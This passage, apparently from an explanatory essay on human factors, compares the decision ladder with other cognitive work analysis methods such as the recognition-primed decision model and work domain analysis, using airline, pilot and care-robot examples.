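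A ladder doesn't show how much time is available, so it would look the same for a crew with forty minutes. Anyone who relies on it alone could give people or machines more steps than they have time for. An analyst can check for this by timing each step in realistic trials and adding up the times along the slowest likely route. The one-minute deadline in the care robot's code has this weakness because it sets when the response is due without showing that anyone can explain insulin to a frightened person in that time.

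### Several decisions at once

Each ladder covers one decision, but some of the hardest situations are combinations of ordinary ones. Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015), in *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, interviewed people who rearrange an airline's flights after disruptions. Heavy snow on its own was fairly familiar to them, but it became a different problem when the hotels were nearly full, transport to the airport was limited and there were few spare aircraft.

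An analyst who drew a separate ladder for each of these problems could conclude that all of them were routine. A care robot with two users could have the same difficulty if one falls while the other is refusing insulin. Each ladder would lead to a clear task, but the robot couldn't do both. The contextual activity template that Elix and Naikar used shows which functions can occur in the same phase of work, which helps an analyst find these conflicts. Somebody still has to decide which task comes first, and that decision may need its own ladder.

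### How someone performs a step

Before offering a tablet, the care robot must confirm that it has found the right person. It could recognise the face, scan a wristband or ask for a name. Face recognition may fail in a dark bedroom, the wristband may be on the bedside table, and a person with dementia may answer to someone else's name. On the ladder, all three methods lead to the same circle, so a designer who relies on the ladder might build only one and leave the robot without a backup.

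Strategies analysis, the next phase of cognitive work analysis, lists the possible methods for each activity. Naikar explains that workers often switch methods partway through as demands change, so designers should support several methods and switching between them.

The recognition-primed decision model describes one such strategy in detail. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it from more than 150 interviews with experienced decision-makers, including fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. An expert recognises a situation as typical, and this brings to mind plausible goals, the cues that matter, what should happen next and a typical action. The expert may then imagine carrying out that action in the present setting, and adjusts it or moves on to another if it has a flaw. The expert takes the first action that seems likely to work well enough.

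*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* found evidence of commanders comparing options side by side at fewer than 12% of decision points. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* cites a study in which anaesthetists dealing with difficult airways made 91% of their decisions by recognition. The fire-ground figure comes from commanders' accounts of past incidents, and a commander who quickly rejected a second option may not remember it or think it worth mentioning.

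Klein (2008) recalls that he and Rasmussen independently reached similar conclusions. Naikar tests how well their accounts fit together by drawing three versions of Klein's model on the decision ladder.

| Version | What the expert does | Path on the ladder | What the path leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple match | Recognises the situation and acts | From observing to the system state and a typical action, then execution | The remembered case or typical pattern that the expert matched |
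| Diagnosis | Notices that the situation doesn't quite fit and looks further | Back to observing, then on as in a simple match | How the expert compared features or built a story to explain them |
| Evaluation | Imagines the action and adjusts or rejects it | From the system state to tasks and procedure, with a check before execution | The mental simulation |

The ladder can show all three paths, but it doesn't explain how the expert's mind gets from one point to the next. It also doesn't show that recognising a situation brings expectations to mind. An analyst can add these expectations, as Naikar does with the possible explosion in the truck fire, but could easily overlook them. For example, a nurse who expects a patient to accept the tablets after breakfast will notice if the patient doesn't, so this expectation belongs on the map.

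Naikar compares the two approaches' origins and concepts, how analysts gather and represent knowledge, and what designers should do with it. The origins and interview methods are similar. On representation, Klein and colleagues object that flow diagrams of mental operations "end up looking like spaghetti graphs". Naikar concedes that the ladder's arrows are misleading, but replies that Rasmussen wanted a template useful for design, not a true picture of the mind.

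The two models differ more in their design advice. Designers who follow Klein's model help people recognise situations and imagine how an action will turn out, while those who follow the ladder must also support novices, and experts in situations they don't recognise. Klein accepts that people sometimes need to compare options systematically. According to Naikar, his conditions for this include an unfamiliar task, low time pressure, a need to justify the decision, and disagreement about the situation or the options. The care robot's conflict meets at least the last two, so although a nurse may recognise nausea at a glance, a fire commander's quick judgement is a poor model for deciding whether safety or autonomy matters more.

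### Naikar and Lintern on what the ladder is

Lintern compared the ladder with Klein's model in 2010, the year Naikar's report appeared. Roth and colleagues note that both concluded the ladder's shortcuts can accommodate recognition-primed decisions. But Naikar treats the ladder as a template for what has to be done and assigns recognition and mental simulation to strategies analysis, while Lintern treats it as a model of how people decide. Richters and colleagues describe Lintern's version, in which the shortcuts across the middle become acts of recognition, and mental simulation can send the decision-maker back to examine the situation more thoroughly.

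Lintern's version is convenient for studying people because one diagram shows both the steps and a common way of performing them. Naikar's separation of the two is better for designing machines. If the diagram already includes mental simulation, an engineer may build a simulator where looking up a fact would be enough, or assume that a trained network simulates outcomes when nobody has checked.

Richters and colleagues used Lintern's version of the ladder to study how 15 controllers and duty managers at a European airline handled an unfamiliar problem. The participants thought aloud while planning for a fictional winter storm unlike any event at the airline in the previous ten years. The researchers placed the participants' statements on the ladder and counted the moves between states of knowledge. They classified moves along the outside of the ladder as knowledge-based and all other moves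 as rule-based.

Even in this unfamiliar situation, 69% of the moves were rule-based. Two experienced decision-makers from the airline then ranked the plans, and participants who made more knowledge-based moves tended to have lower-ranked plans (Spearman's rho = −0.518, p < .05). Richters and colleagues suggest that successful participants broke the storm down into smaller problems they already knew how to solve, such as flights arriving late or crews running out of working hours.

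The sample was small, and one of the two judges had also been a participant, though the ranking took place two years later. The correlation could also arise because people who were struggling had to reason more. But the ladder shows only which routes are possible, not which works best, and the result is still a reason not to assume that the full route over the top produces better decisions.

### Three models of one emergency

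The dual engine failure study directly compares three models by applying them to the same interviews with eight pilots. The models are the decision ladder, Klein's model and the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In the perceptual cycle model, what people already know directs where they look and what they do, and what they find then changes what they know.

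| Model | What it brought out | Resulting design advice | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition-primed decision model | The turning point when the crew has shut down one engine and realises that the other can't keep the aircraft flying | Show the damage to both engines at once, early and in a familiar form | Other people and equipment, and the exchange of information with them |
| Decision ladder | No shortcuts from the situation to action, but two from the tasks back to fresh information | Have an aid work through the options and present the target state and the tasks | The individual pilot's experience and thinking |
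| Perceptual cycle model | A sequence of 18 steps that includes the initial surprise, the captain taking control and the Mayday call | Keep the engine information accurate and up to date throughout | Less help with specifying what an aid has to supply |

The researchers recommend the ladder for deciding what an automated aid should provide, and the perceptual cycle model for reviewing how the aid would fit into the pilot's work. This is sensible because the ladder alone does not show that a startled pilot may fail to take in a new display.

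Their other contrasts are less convincing. They treat Klein's model as considering options one at a time and the other two as comparing several at once. But each pilot gave only one account, so this difference comes from the models, not from what the pilots did. Naikar's drawings also show that the ladder can represent an expert who considers a single option. They also object that Klein's model doesn't require decisions to be justifiable, because it accepts an option that is merely good enough, but a captain who picks the first runway within reach could easily justify that choice.

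The researchers acknowledge that time pressure and surprise could change what pilots do in a real emergency, and they planned to test the models and the proposed aids in a flight simulator.

### Whether people will trust the machine

The aid suggested by the ladder would take pilots from the state of the engines straight to the tasks, so they wouldn't have to work out the options themselves. The ladder shows this shortcut as a single arrow, and a designer can't tell from the arrow whether the aid will save time or cause errors. A pilot who distrusts the aid may repeat the steps it was supposed to save and lose valuable seconds, while one who trusts it too much may follow a wrong suggestion, as some students apparently did in the missile experiment.

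Roth and colleagues propose using the ladder as a template for studying this kind of change. Researchers can track people's eye movements or ask them to think aloud to see whether a new aid alters their path through the ladder. If people are expected to handle unfamiliar situations, the study should include some. To learn about trust, researchers also need trials in which the aid is wrong. A pilot who never looks back at the engine readings in those trials is probably relying on the aid without checking it.

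### Events nobody anticipated

A ladder covers only situations that somebody can name in advance. Suppose an overnight power cut warms the fridge where the care robot's user keeps insulin. The next morning, the robot establishes that the insulin is critical and urgent, and that the user is willing to take it. The robot has answered every question on the ladder correctly, but the ladder doesn't include a question about whether the insulin still works.

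Work domain analysis starts from the surroundings of the work instead of an event. Its main diagram, the abstraction hierarchy, links physical things to the functions they serve, and those functions to the purposes of the whole system. It would link the fridge to keeping medicine effective, and that function to keeping the user well. A carer who found the fridge off could follow these links to the insulin even if the analyst had never imagined a power cut. *Modeling Patient Treatment With Medical Records* adds that this analysis can also include professional values and culture, which matter in a home as much as equipment does.

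A work domain analysis can also include automation. In *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007) observed that published analyses had not explored how to represent automated components. As a test case, they modelled a camera and its automated parts as separate systems in an abstraction hierarchy, then mapped the control tasks on a decision ladder.

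The ladder showed how the camera's automatic actions alternate with the user's, while the hierarchy showed which components the automation uses for control and how they serve the camera's functions and purposes. Suppose someone photographs a friend in front of a bright window and the face comes out dark. A ladder can show that the camera set the exposure before the user pressed the button. To correct the picture, the user also has to know that the camera measured the light from the whole scene and that the window dominated the reading, a relationship that belongs in the hierarchy.

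Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that people who operate automation need this second kind of information, and that a control task analysis alone would not normally produce it. A carer who takes over from the robot needs it too. The ladder shows that the robot has checked the medicine list, while a hierarchy could show that the list depends on an update from the pharmacy, which may not have arrived. But the hierarchy doesn't show what to do next, and an analyst can omit the pharmacy from it as easily as they can omit a question from a ladder.

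### Whether two analysts would draw the same map

A finished ladder doesn't show how much it depends on the person who drew it. The dual engine failure study doesn't report how closely the second researcher's version matched the first. The reviewing pilot changed the tasks, which suggests that at least that part depended on who did the analysis.

Richters and colleagues do give agreement figures, for a narrower task. Two people independently coded what three of the participants had said. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

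κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of codes on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If they agree on 80% and chance would produce 20%, kappa is 0.75. Kappa for the three transcripts was 0.75, 0.72 and 0.78, and one person then coded the remaining twelve alone.

That is good agreement, but it applies to small elements of speech, which the researchers then matched to places on the ladder. Someone drawing a ladder from interviews also has to choose the boundaries of the decision and identify missing questions, and two analysts could easily differ on both.

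The figures also don't show whether analysts would assign the same SRK levels. Richters and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the level of a move, because their rule determined it from the route. Two people who apply this rule to the same coded transcript will always get the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. A controller who silently reasons through a step and mentions only the result, as Rasmussen's operators often did, will appear to have taken a shortcut.

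A team that needs to rely on a map can check it by having two analysts each draw a ladder from the same interviews, then counting the entries that appear on only one ladder. The analysts can also separately classify the same list of steps by SRK level, so that the team can calculate kappa. They should finish both tasks before discussing the map, because afterwards their agreement will partly reflect the discussion.

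### Matching the question to the method

| What the mapper wants to know | Method |
|---|---|
| What does someone have to establish before acting? | Decision ladder |
| How likely is each outcome, and how much does it matter? | Decision tree or influence diagram |
| Is there enough time for all the steps? | Timed trials of the slowest likely route |
| Which decisions may have to be made together? | Contextual activity template |
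| What are the different ways to perform a step? | Strategies analysis |
| How do experts act so quickly in familiar situations? | Recognition-primed decision model |
| How do a person's expectations and surroundings affect each other during an event? | Perceptual cycle model |
| Will people rely on the machine only when they should? | Trials in which its advice is sometimes wrong |
| What will people need when something unforeseen happens? | Work domain analysis |
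| Who could perform each step, and how would they coordinate? | Social organisation and cooperation analysis |
| What skills, rules and knowledge will people need? | Worker competencies analysis |
| Would another analyst produce the same map? | Independent mapping, with a measure of agreement |
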